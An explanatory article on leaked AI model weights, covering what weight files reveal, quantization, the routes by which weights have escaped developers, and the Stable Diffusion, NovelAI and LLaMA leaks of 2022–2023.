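# Leaked weights of unreleased AI models, from Stable Diffusion and LLaMA to Miqu and after

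## What a weight file contains and how one gets out

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with the weights, a fairly short program and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep their weights secret, and some share them only under conditions. Several times since 2022, weights have reached the public before the developer released them, or without a release. The first to leak were those of image generators, in 2022. The best-known cases since are LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta that spread in March 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that appeared under that name in January 2024. The US research organization RAND (2024) cited both when it counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

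### The files

Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint can come from the middle or end of a training run, so a leaked one may not be the model the developer later sells. The long first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types. Fine-tuning, usually much shorter, then trains it for a particular use, such as following instructions.

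Running a model requires two small additions to the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The configuration file lists the network's settings, such as the number of layers. The tokenizer is the table that splits text into tokens (whole words or fragments) and gives each one a number, and with the wrong table the model receives gibberish. *quantize*, a page of instructions for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, shows a typical folder. The folder is for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion weights) and holds a configuration file, tokenizer files, a licence, a readme and the weights, which are split into four parts.

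Weight files store numbers in arrays called tensors, most of which are rectangular tables. A file in Hugging Face's *safetensors* format begins with a readable list of every tensor's name, shape and number type, which anyone can inspect without loading the weights. A file in the older pickle format can run arbitrary code when a computer opens it, which is a hazard when the uploader is anonymous. A third format, GGUF, packs weights, settings and tokenizer into one file. The llama.cpp project introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats.

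### From shapes to an architecture

The list of shapes reveals most of a network's architecture. LLaMA 7B, the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, is a good example because anyone can check the result against the dimensions published in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which draws on earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (each token passes through the network as a list of 4,096 numbers), a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

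Each layer has four square attention matrices, three feed-forward matrices and two short vectors that keep the numbers in a stable range. Outside the layers, the model has one more such vector, one matrix that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and one that turns the final list into a prediction of the next token.

| Part | Shape | Number in the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vocabulary matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 1 | 131,072,000 |
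| Attention matrices | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 × 32 = 128 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 11,008 | 3 × 32 = 96 | 4,328,521,728 |
| Normalization vectors | 4,096 | 2 × 32 + 1 = 65 | 266,240 |
| Output vocabulary matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 1 | 131,072,000 |
| Total | | | 6,738,415,616 |

The total is about 6.74 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the weights), which agrees with the 6.7 billion that Touvron and colleagues report; "7B" is rounded. Some models use a single vocabulary matrix for both input and output. If LLaMA 7B did, it would have 6.61 billion parameters, which would not match the published figure.

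Besides the total, the list gives clues to the model's design. Each layer has three feed-forward matrices, where the original transformer had two, which suggests a gated design, and Touvron and colleagues name one, SwiGLU. The paper sets the feed-forward width at two-thirds of four times the model's width, or about 10,923. Rounding that up to the next multiple of 256 gives the 11,008 in the list.

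But the shapes of the matrices don't reveal every setting. LLaMA 7B splits its attention into 32 parallel "heads" of 128 numbers each. If Meta had chosen 64 heads of 64 numbers, every matrix in the table would have the same shape. The shapes also don't reveal the longest text the model was built to handle. These settings belong in the configuration, and the GGUF specification from ggml, the software library behind llama.cpp, requires a Llama-type file to include both. Someone who has only the weights must guess the missing values and check whether the model produces sensible text, which is seldom a serious obstacle. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

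### Quantization

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB. Quantization rounds each weight to a coarser scale that needs fewer bits. At 5 bits per weight, the same model takes about 44 GB (70 × 5 ÷ 8).

Real "5-bit" files are somewhat larger because small groups of weights share scaling factors, which also take up space. An earlier release of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 5.50 and 5.65 bits per weight for its two main 5-bit versions of Llama 2 70B, which makes the files 48 to 49 GB.

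The loss of quality is fairly small. On the same page, LLaMA 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text, rises from 5.91 at 16 bits to 5.99 at 5.5 bits and 6.16 at 4.5 bits, while the file shrinks from 13 GB to 4.3 GB and 3.5 GB. The project now marks these figures as outdated, but they describe the kind of tool people had when LLaMA spread.

Because quantization rounds the weights, nobody outside can restore the original numbers if only a quantized copy leaks, and llama.cpp warns that quantizing such a copy again can severely reduce quality. Quantization also weakens a defence against theft. RAND's researchers expect the size of the largest models, which runs to terabytes, to make copying easier to notice and prevent. A 5-bit copy is less than a third the size of a 16-bit one, and a 44 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick.

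### What weights can and cannot show

An outsider can learn the network's layout, its numerical format and, if the tokenizer was included, the tokens in its vocabulary from the file alone. They can rely on these details even when the uploader is anonymous, because a file with any of them wrong would fail to load or would produce nonsense.

Names and descriptions deserve much less trust, because a leaker can leave them blank or falsify them. The ggml specification has optional fields for the author, organization, parent model and training datasets, which whoever makes the file fills in. llama.cpp includes an option for overwriting such entries. Uploaders also supply the information in the model card, the description page that accompanies an upload. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks them to declare the licence, datasets and base model themselves.

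Other facts require experiments. Anyone who can run a model can measure its ability on standard tests. Determining its lineage, meaning which earlier model's weights it was built from, requires comparing its weights or outputs with those of candidate ancestors. Tests can also reveal a little about training data. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word was almost certainly trained on that passage, but this reveals almost nothing about the rest of its training data.

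A weight file does not record what data a model was trained on, how long training took or why its developers made the choices they did. The LLaMA paper gives examples of all three. Touvron and colleagues report that 67% of the training mixture came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from books. They trained the 7B model on one trillion tokens and the 65B model on 1.4 trillion, the latter in about 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips. They say they trained small models for so long because a smaller model costs less to run once training is over. Training compute can't be worked out from the file alone either, since the usual estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens and the file supplies only the number of parameters. The cost of training is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on prices and on failed runs.

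*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, but a subtle training trick may leave no obvious signature. Weights reveal most architectural ideas but few of the ideas about data and training, which are often what a competitor would most like to know.

### Who holds the weights

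Developers differ in how widely they share weights. The most restrictive approach is hosted access, in which customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft and let everyone else use its most capable models over the network, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The least restrictive approach is to publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies once the weights are public.

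Gated release lies between them, with the developer giving weights to applicants or partners it approves. Meta released the first LLaMA this way, through an application form, and still gates the Llama models it distributes through Hugging Face. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions, applicants must fill in their details, accept a licence and wait up to a few days for a review. A gate controls who receives a copy, but the developer then depends on the recipient to keep to the licence.

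Most of this traffic runs through the Hub, Hugging Face's site for hosting models from companies and hobbyists. The Hub holds over 3 million models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Many derive from other models, and in May 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a filter that hides every fine-tune, adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model), merge and quantization, leaving only base models. Because one company runs the Hub, a developer whose weights turn up there can send it a takedown notice, a formal demand to remove a file, usually made under US copyright law.

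Torrents are much harder to stop. BitTorrent, the system behind them, splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also uploads pieces to others. There is no central copy to delete, and the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

### Routes of escape

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might get model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. It wrote the list for defenders who may face foreign intelligence services. The public leaks since 2022 all happened through one of five simpler routes.

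One route is a break-in, where an outsider gets into the developer's systems and copies files. This happened in 2022 to NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools. An intruder may take source code and internal files as well as weights, so a break-in can reveal more than the other routes do.

Under a gated release, any approved recipient can leak the weights, and each applicant the developer accepts means another copy on machines it does not control. LLaMA very probably leaked this way. Customers who run a model on their own hardware pose a similar risk on a smaller scale. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Miqu. A developer with few customers can give each a slightly different copy, with a watermark hidden in the weights that identifies the recipient, which helps trace a leak but does not prevent it.

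Hosting companies hold weights too, because many developers run their models on rented machines. Even excellent security at the developer may not protect the copies on a supplier's machines. RAND's list includes vendors with access to information and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. A breach at a hosting company in autumn 2026 was an example of this risk.

In the last route, a developer, or a partner preparing for launch day, uploads the files too soon or leaves them open to view by mistake. On the Hub, a single setting separates a private model from a public one, and Hugging Face advises developers to check their documentation before they switch it. People who watch for new uploads can copy the files within minutes, before anyone corrects the mistake. Such a leak often includes the full configuration and a draft model card, but the developer usually meant to publish what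 it reveals anyway.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The public record fits that view if "insiders" includes partners and customers. But that record is limited, and public leaks are weak evidence of how often theft happens, because a thief who keeps the weights for private use has no reason to post them.

### Neighbouring cases

News reports also use "leak" for several kinds of events in which no weights get out. Leaked source code can expose a developer's methods, sometimes in more detail than the weights would, but nobody can run the model with it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a weight file gives a thief a capability that is usable immediately, while knowledge of a training method can improve many future models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

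Unauthorized use of a hosted model differs from a weight leak because the weights remain on the server. Someone with a stolen password can query the model, but the developer can cancel the account, whereas it has no way to revoke access to a copied file.

Imitation is harder to classify. In distillation, an imitator collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's responses. RAND lists both because it covers mimicry as well as theft, and the experts it consulted were very unsure how feasible such attacks are. Distillation differs from a leak in what it reveals, though. The imitator's model may behave much like the original, but it has its own weights and often its own architecture, so its tensor shapes don't reveal the original's design.

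## Image models in 2022: Stable Diffusion and the NovelAI break-in

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI was preparing to publish Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. The company had already given the weights to researchers, and a copy appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, days before the public release on 22 August. This first leak revealed almost nothing about the model, but a break-in less than two months later revealed much more. The intruder took both weights and training code from NovelAI, a company with a private anime version of Stable Diffusion.

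### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion consists of three networks. A text encoder from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The U-Net, the largest part, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by those numbers. It works on a compressed picture, which the third network, the VAE, expands into pixels.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages. When the company opened the weights to researchers, more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (Kirn, 2022) reported the research release on 10 August. Hugging Face hosted the weights for people with access, while anyone could read the code and the model card. The model needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, so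 a leaked copy would run on a good gaming computer.

The date of the leak is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* gives 17 August. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts it 12 days after the first hosted release. That release must have been a test before 10 August, because a leak 12 days after 10 August would have fallen on 22 August, the day the programmer Simon Willison linked to the general release in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022). The public therefore had the weights a few days early, presumably from someone with research access.

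Users of 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model, according to the AI Incident Database, and the trade publication ActuIA also reported nude images. Stability AI did not mention the leak in its announcement of the general release, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The company asked people to use the model ethically and legally, and it described a safety classifier that filters out unsuitable images and has settings users could readily adjust. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, did answer the broader objection that the model would produce convincing fakes. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2022), he thought fake images were going to multiply anyway and people would learn to distrust what they saw.

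People learned little from the leak about how Stable Diffusion worked, because Stability AI had already published the code, named the training data (LAION-Aesthetics, a selection from a public collection of web images) and described the computer cluster. Researchers had received version 1.3, and the public got version 1.4, which the company said had been trained for a few more steps.

The leak defeated the purpose of a staged release, which is to leave time between stages to study harms and watch for misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* cites it as an example of why developers need to prevent leaks during that time. But the few days' head start probably explains little of the later abuse, because the official version had the same weaknesses. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), users who downloaded the system could easily switch off the filter, and nobody could enforce the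 terms of use. The training data also contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including images of child abuse. DreamBooth, a method released that September, probably mattered more than the leak, because it let anyone adapt the model to a particular person from three to five photographs.

### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022 Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it. In the public discussion thread *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property. He added that Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had, and marked the page as disputed while Hugging Face waited for a formal legal request.

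Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that version 1.5 continued research that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had already published, and he thanked Stability AI for a "compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

So the same file went from leak to legitimate release unchanged. The model drew on LAION's data, university research, Runway's staff and Stability AI's computers, so the right to release it depended on what the partners had agreed, which neither company set out in the thread. Runway had a good argument in Stability AI's own launch announcement, which credits Esser and Rombach with leading the work. Stability AI had paid for a great deal of computing, but funding a project does not by itself give the sponsor control over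 publication. The withdrawal suggests that its claim was weak, although one commenter thought the company might also have wanted to avoid bad press.

Several users argued that the model's licence settled the matter. The licence, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M, lets anyone distribute Stable Diffusion and its derivatives, and version 1.5 was made by training an earlier version further. This is a good reply to the charge that Runway had no licence to build on the model, but a weaker one to a charge that Runway had broken a promise to wait, because a general permission to publish does not cancel a separate agreement between partners.

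The companies' accounts of who made the model stayed vague. Stability AI (2023) told a US House committee in May 2023 that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion. *Stable Safety*, the company's page on its child-safety commitments, refers separately to versions it developed exclusively. By then, a model's developer could be blamed as well as credited for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Runway created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, and that this version had been particularly implicated in producing child abuse images.

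### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI's weights, by contrast, were clearly leaked without permission. Anlatan launched NovelAI in June 2021 as a subscription service for writing stories with AI. The company had early research access to Stable Diffusion, and on 3 October 2022 it added an image generator made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on anime pictures. Subscribers paid $10 to $25 a month and never received the weights.

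Three days later, on 6 October, the company announced a breach of its code repositories. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that the attackers released the image model and its training code, and that anyone could download both through file sharing. The best-known weight file was named "animefull-final-pruned". A "pruned" image model file usually omits data needed only for further training, so this was probably a copy prepared for use in the service.

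Anlatan (2022) sent a takedown notice on 30 November 2022 to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, complaining that a user was distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. The user's page had links to the leaked software and a copy of "hydra", the backend software that runs Anlatan's service. Anlatan said the original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access.

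### How NovelAI changed Stable Diffusion

On 11 October, five days after the breach, NovelAI published a technical post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. It does not mention the breach, but it describes most of the methods that readers of the leaked files were trying to understand.

#### The second-to-last layer of CLIP

The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion has 12 layers, each of which outputs an updated list of numbers for every token in the prompt. Ordinary Stable Diffusion passes the last layer's output to the U-Net, but NovelAI used the output of the second-to-last layer.

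CLIP was originally built to match pictures with captions, which it does by condensing a whole caption into a single short list of numbers. NovelAI wrote that the values change abruptly in the last layer, which prepares them for this condensing. The second-to-last layer is less specialized and may keep more detail about the separate words. The company credited the idea of using that layer to Imagen, Google's image generator, and to discussions among members of EleutherAI, an open research group.

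Its engineers first tried the change without any new training. Stable Diffusion still followed prompts, though slightly less accurately, as long as they applied CLIP's final normalization step, which rescales the numbers to the expected range. They then trained the model on the new input. One test prompt was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", which names a singer with turquoise hair. With the last layer, the red tended to spread to her hair and eyes until a certain point in training. With the second-to-last layer, the model learned to keep the colours apart more quickly. NovelAI gave examples but no measurements, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

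Like the number of attention heads in LLaMA, this choice of layer can't be read from the list of tensors, because both layers output lists of the same length. Hobbyist programs call the setting "CLIP skip", and a value of 2 selects the second-to-last layer.

#### Grouping images by shape

Graphics chips process training images efficiently in batches, but all the images in a batch must have the same dimensions, so developers usually cropped everything to a square. A central square crop of a 1,000-by-1,500-pixel portrait removes 250 rows of pixels from the top and 250 from the bottom, a third of the picture. NovelAI blamed this practice for generated people without heads or feet. Cropping also makes some captions wrong, since a picture tagged "crown" may no longer show one.

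NovelAI sorted images into "buckets" by aspect ratio, the ratio of width to height, and built each batch from a single bucket. To set the bucket sizes, the program starts with a width of 256 pixels and takes the greatest height that keeps the area within 512 × 768 pixels and the height within 1,024. It then increases the width by 64 pixels and repeats until the width reaches 1,024. A width of 256 gives 256 × 1,024, because the height limit applies, while a width of 512 gives 512 × 768. The program then does the same with width and height exchanged, deletes duplicates and adds a 512 × 512 bucket.

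The program puts each picture in the bucket with the closest aspect ratio and discards any whose shape is too extreme. The 1,000 by 1,500 portrait has the same proportions as the 512 × 768 bucket, so it needs no trimming. The program scales other pictures to cover the bucket, then trims the excess. NovelAI reported that this usually removed fewer than 32 pixels.

NovelAI's program picked buckets at random, with odds proportional to the number of pictures left in each. If one bucket held 9,000 pictures and another 1,000, the large one would come up about nine times in ten. With equal odds, the small bucket would run out early, and the rest of the training round would consist of pictures of a single shape.

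#### Longer prompts

CLIP accepts only 75 tokens of text, which can be too few for a long list of tags. NovelAI raised the limit to 225 by splitting the prompt into pieces of 75, encoding each separately and joining the results. The U-Net can process the longer input without changes to its weights because it applies the same matrices to any number of tokens. NovelAI found that the original Stable Diffusion could already use some of the additional text, and varied the length of prompts in training to improve this.

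There is a complication. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference. If *c* is the prediction with the prompt, *u* the one without and *s* a chosen strength, it uses *u* + *s*(*c* − *u*). Both need text input of the same length, so NovelAI had to pad the empty prompt to match. (The company's own formula has the subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

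#### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork, in NovelAI's sense, is a small additional network that steers a large one without altering its weights. The company had developed the idea for its text models so that customers could switch between styles. The name is confusing because Ha and colleagues had used it in 2016 for networks that generate or modify another network's weights.

NovelAI attached its hypernetworks to the cross-attention layers, where the U-Net takes in information from the prompt. At such a layer, each part of the picture produces a list of numbers called a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys to calculate how much each token matters for that part of the picture, then mixes in the tokens' values in those proportions. A hypernetwork modifies the keys and values, which changes how the prompt affects the picture,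 and leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged.

The engineers found that the shallow layers soon overfitted, memorizing the examples instead of learning a style, so they added a penalty in training to limit this. NovelAI reported, again without publishing scores, results as good as fine-tuning or better in some cases, especially with few example pictures. It said this was because fine-tuning on a small set damages the model's general ability, whereas a hypernetwork leaves the original model intact.

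### Danbooru and the training code

NovelAI's training images came from Danbooru, a site where users collect anime pictures and label them with detailed tags. The company had named Danbooru as a source on Twitter before the break-in, and by 5 October the site had said that it had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone the company's use of artists' work. Many of the pictures on Danbooru are copied from other sites, so artists had objected before the files leaked.

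The technical post adds only that NovelAI worked with "tag based prompts", without explaining how the company turned Danbooru's labels into training captions. The main account of that process is *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous hobbyist guide from December 2023 that draws on the leaked code. According to the guide, NovelAI took some of the tags on each picture, shuffled them and used the result as the caption. Shuffling stops a model from attaching meaning to a tag's position, and leaving some tags out teaches it to cope with incomplete descriptions. The guide blames this method for images that feel "stiff" and for the model's trouble separating concepts.

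According to the same guide, NovelAI deliberately removed artists' names from the captions, so users could not easily ask for a particular artist's style. It also chose to leave out comics, probably because Danbooru has so many that multi-panel pages would have crowded out single pictures.

These claims rest on an anonymous reading of stolen code, which is not strong evidence, but anyone with the weights can test them, because a model trained without artists' names should respond poorly to prompts that use those names. The guide also says that the later third version was trained on artist tags, unlike the leaked one.

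| Subject | What NovelAI made public | What the leak added |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last CLIP layer | Method and reasons | Weights trained this way |
| Aspect ratio buckets | Full procedure | Nothing clearly new |
| 225-token prompts | Full procedure | Nothing clearly new |
| Hypernetworks | Where they attach and how to limit overfitting | Trained hypernetwork files, by users' accounts |
| Danbooru | Its use as a source, before the breach | Caption method; removal of comics and artists' names |
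| First anime model | Paid access only | The weights |
| Server software | Nothing | Part of the code |

NovelAI thus published most of the clever engineering itself. Because the post came after the break-in, outsiders can't tell whether the company had already planned it or decided that secrecy no longer served a purpose. Most of what the post left out concerned data. The public learned about the captions and exclusions because the intruder took code. If "animefull-final-pruned" alone had leaked, users could have noticed that artists' names had little effect, but could only have guessed why.

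### How the files spread

Anlatan's takedown notice of 30 November, eight weeks after the break-in, names one GitHub project and 23 "forks", copies that other users had made of it. GitHub gave the owners of some or all of these pages a chance to make changes before it disabled anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that removal from a hosting site hinders casual users. However, it could not remove the copies in file-sharing networks.

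Some users denied that the files were stolen. In the thread about Stable Diffusion 1.5, one commenter argued that NovelAI's models, hypernetworks and VAE files fell under Stable Diffusion's licence, which allows everyone to distribute derivatives, and that only the company's source code was private. But the passages the commenter quoted only allow a company to distribute a derivative. They don't require it to do so, and they don't authorize a break-in. It is harder to say what rights a person has in a copy that reached them this way, and the thread did not resolve that question.

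The leak had measurable effects in China, where foreign image generators were hard to use and, according to Zhang and colleagues, there was no domestic one before October 2022. The leaked model and tutorials spread quickly on Chinese social media. The researchers treated the leak as a natural experiment. Using 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on a large Chinese site where customers commission artists, they compared the market for anime character paintings with the market for wallpapers. Since NovelAI's model produced only anime images, they assumed it would affect only the paintings.

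They report that the leak lowered average prices for character paintings by 64%, while the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% price cut and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. The figures fit together as changes in logarithms, a common unit in such studies, since −0.64 and 1.21 add to 0.57, close to the reported 0.56 for revenue. If so, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

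Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, and artists who had registered before the leak received 97% of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established artists gained. That may be too optimistic, since more orders at much lower prices can mean more work for the same income, unless the artists used the model to save time. The comparison also assumes that, without the leak, the market for anime paintings would have changed in the same way as the market for wallpapers. The two markets had moved in parallel before October, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

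### Copied code and merged weights

A programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 had written a popular free interface, often called by the same name, for running Stable Diffusion at home. After the leak, people accused the programmer of copying NovelAI's code into it. Stability AI became involved in the dispute. A commenter in the thread on version 1.5 called the affair a "falsehood" and counted it among three recent reversals by the company.

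Similar behaviour would not prove copying. A program that uses NovelAI's hypernetwork files has to apply them at the same points in the U-Net as NovelAI's software does, so two programmers working independently would write similar code. From 11 October they could also follow the company's own description. An innocent explanation is harder before that date, though a programmer could work out part of the design from the names and shapes inside a hypernetwork file. Both programs might also have drawn on the same source, since the commenter who discussed the licence claimed that NovelAI had copied files from open-source projects. Matches in details that the task does not dictate, such as comments, unusual variable names or mistakes, would be stronger evidence of copying.

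The weights stayed in use longer because hobbyists could merge them with those of other models. The simplest merge is a weighted average. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in another, a merge that takes 75% of the first and 25% of the second sets it to 0.25, and the program repeats this for every weight. The models must have identical layouts, which fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.x normally do. Merging requires no training data or expensive hardware, and nobody can tell from the layout of the merged file which models went into it.

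OrangeMixs, a collection of merged anime models on Hugging Face, is one likely descendant of the leaked NovelAI model. An anonymous account filed a complaint there that the recipe for the merges included "animefull-final-pruned" and that all the AbyssOrangeMix models in the collection therefore broke their licence. The account called itself "githubLEAKnovelai" and evidently had a grievance, so its claim alone is weak evidence. However, anyone who has the listed models can check the recipe by repeating the merge and comparing the resulting weights with the published ones.

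A recommendation to set CLIP skip to 2 is much weaker evidence that a model descends from NovelAI's weights. A model merged mostly from those weights would probably work best with that setting, but so would any model whose maker had read the post of 11 October and trained on CLIP's second-to-last layer.

### What NovelAI released later

NovelAI itself eventually released the weights of its second anime model, NovelAI Diffusion Anime V2, which had never leaked, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*. In the model card, which a user has reposted on Hugging Face, NovelAI calls it "our old, more capable SD1.5 based anime model" and offers the weights for research and personal use. SD1.5 is the version of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI once tried to have removed.

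The card has no date. The hobbyist guide, last edited on 1 October 2024, describes V2 as available through NovelAI's service and does not mention a download. This suggests that the release came after that date, though the guide's entry may be out of date.

V2 is covered by both Stable Diffusion's CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence and CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and obliges anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms. This removed a legal doubt about V2 for the hobbyists, but it did not legalize the stolen copies of the first model.

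The release contains only the U-Net and the VAE. NovelAI tells users to copy the other parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it must have left the text encoder unchanged during training. The model card also links to the source code for aspect ratio bucketing, which NovelAI had released under the MIT licence.

For its third anime model, released in November 2023, NovelAI kept the weights private but published its methods. The model builds on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion whose version 0.9 had leaked that year. The technical report *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan et al., 2024) describes the company's changes to the training process.

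## LLaMA in March 2023: how the weights spread and what they added to the paper

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download the weights. Unlike the NovelAI leak, this one required no break-in, because Meta was already sending the weights to researchers who applied. Meta had also published a detailed paper and the code for running the model, so the leak taught outsiders little about LLaMA's design, but it let them run, test and change the model.

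### From application form to torrent

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) called the announcement a public release, though the public could not download the weights. Meta offered four sizes under a noncommercial licence and promised to consider applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions Touvron and colleagues supplied with the code, successful applicants received an email with a "signed URL", a web address containing a code that the server accepts in place of a password. They pasted it into Meta's download script to fetch the files. The Decoder reported, based on Reddit comments, that Meta approved people without much questioning.

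Reports differ by a day on when the torrent appeared on 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give Friday 3 March. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user named "llamanon" posted it on Thursday at 9:45 pm Indian time, in a thread where people tried out role-playing chatbots. It was also Thursday in Europe and America at that moment, so time zones don't explain the difference. The link may have taken a day to spread beyond that thread. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked.

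Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. Anyone can submit such a proposal, known as a pull request, and visitors can read it while the owner decides whether to accept it, so people who came to Meta's page to apply could find the leaked copy there. The pull request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process.

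Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they came from. But it conceded in a press statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and it soon began sending takedown notices. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones for The Verge and found they matched.

### The leaker's download link

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, helped spread the files and gave The Verge a long account, which he later published. He had started downloading the torrent and, impatient with its speed, looked through the files that had already arrived. He found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which fetched the weights directly from Meta at up to 220 MB per second. Presser posted the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. He then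 copied the weights to Cloudflare's storage service, which doesn't charge for outgoing traffic, and changed his script to download from there.

shawwn, in *llama-dl*, the page he kept updating that weekend, recorded these events as they happened. He noted at 2:43 in the morning that Meta had closed the link and at 3:58 that his own copy was ready, which roughly agrees with the 90 minutes he mentioned in the interview. An early test run had fetched everything in 19 minutes and 21 seconds, or about 200 MB per second, while the torrent was managing 11. That speed suggests a large company's servers, and a personal link is what Meta's instructions would lead one to expect. The story is therefore credible, although it rests on Presser's word. It applies only to that first night, however, because people who used his page afterwards got the files from his copy.

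Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code" in the model, and that Meta had put it there to catch leakers. This looks like a garbled description of the signed download link. Presser wrote that the torrent included the download script, into which Meta had told applicants to paste their signed URL. The identifier was therefore in a small text file that came with the weights. Presser expected Meta to search its list of links for the matching applicant. Even a match would only identify who received the link, since an applicant could have shared the files with a colleague who then posted them.

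A second identifier, a watermark in the weights themselves, is harder to rule out. Presser's downloaded files must have been identical to the leaked ones, because a BitTorrent program checks every piece of a file against a fingerprint stored in the torrent, and his program began sharing the files immediately. But he had used the leaker's link, so both copies would have carried the same mark if Meta had marked each applicant's copy. Di Ferrante's comparison is better evidence against a watermark, provided that his official copy came from a separate application and that he compared the files exactly. The Verge gives neither detail.

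### What Meta had already published

The LLaMA paper gives the dimensions of all four models and the number of GPU-hours it took to train each one. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip, here an Nvidia A100, running for an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 |
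| 13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 40 | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 6,656 | 52 | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 |

(Presser and The Verge call the third model 30B.)

Touvron and colleagues list three changes to the original transformer and credit each to an earlier model.

- RMSNorm keeps numbers in a stable range by dividing each list by the square root of its average squared value, then multiplying every entry by a learned weight. Following GPT-3, Meta applied this step before each part of a layer instead of after it.
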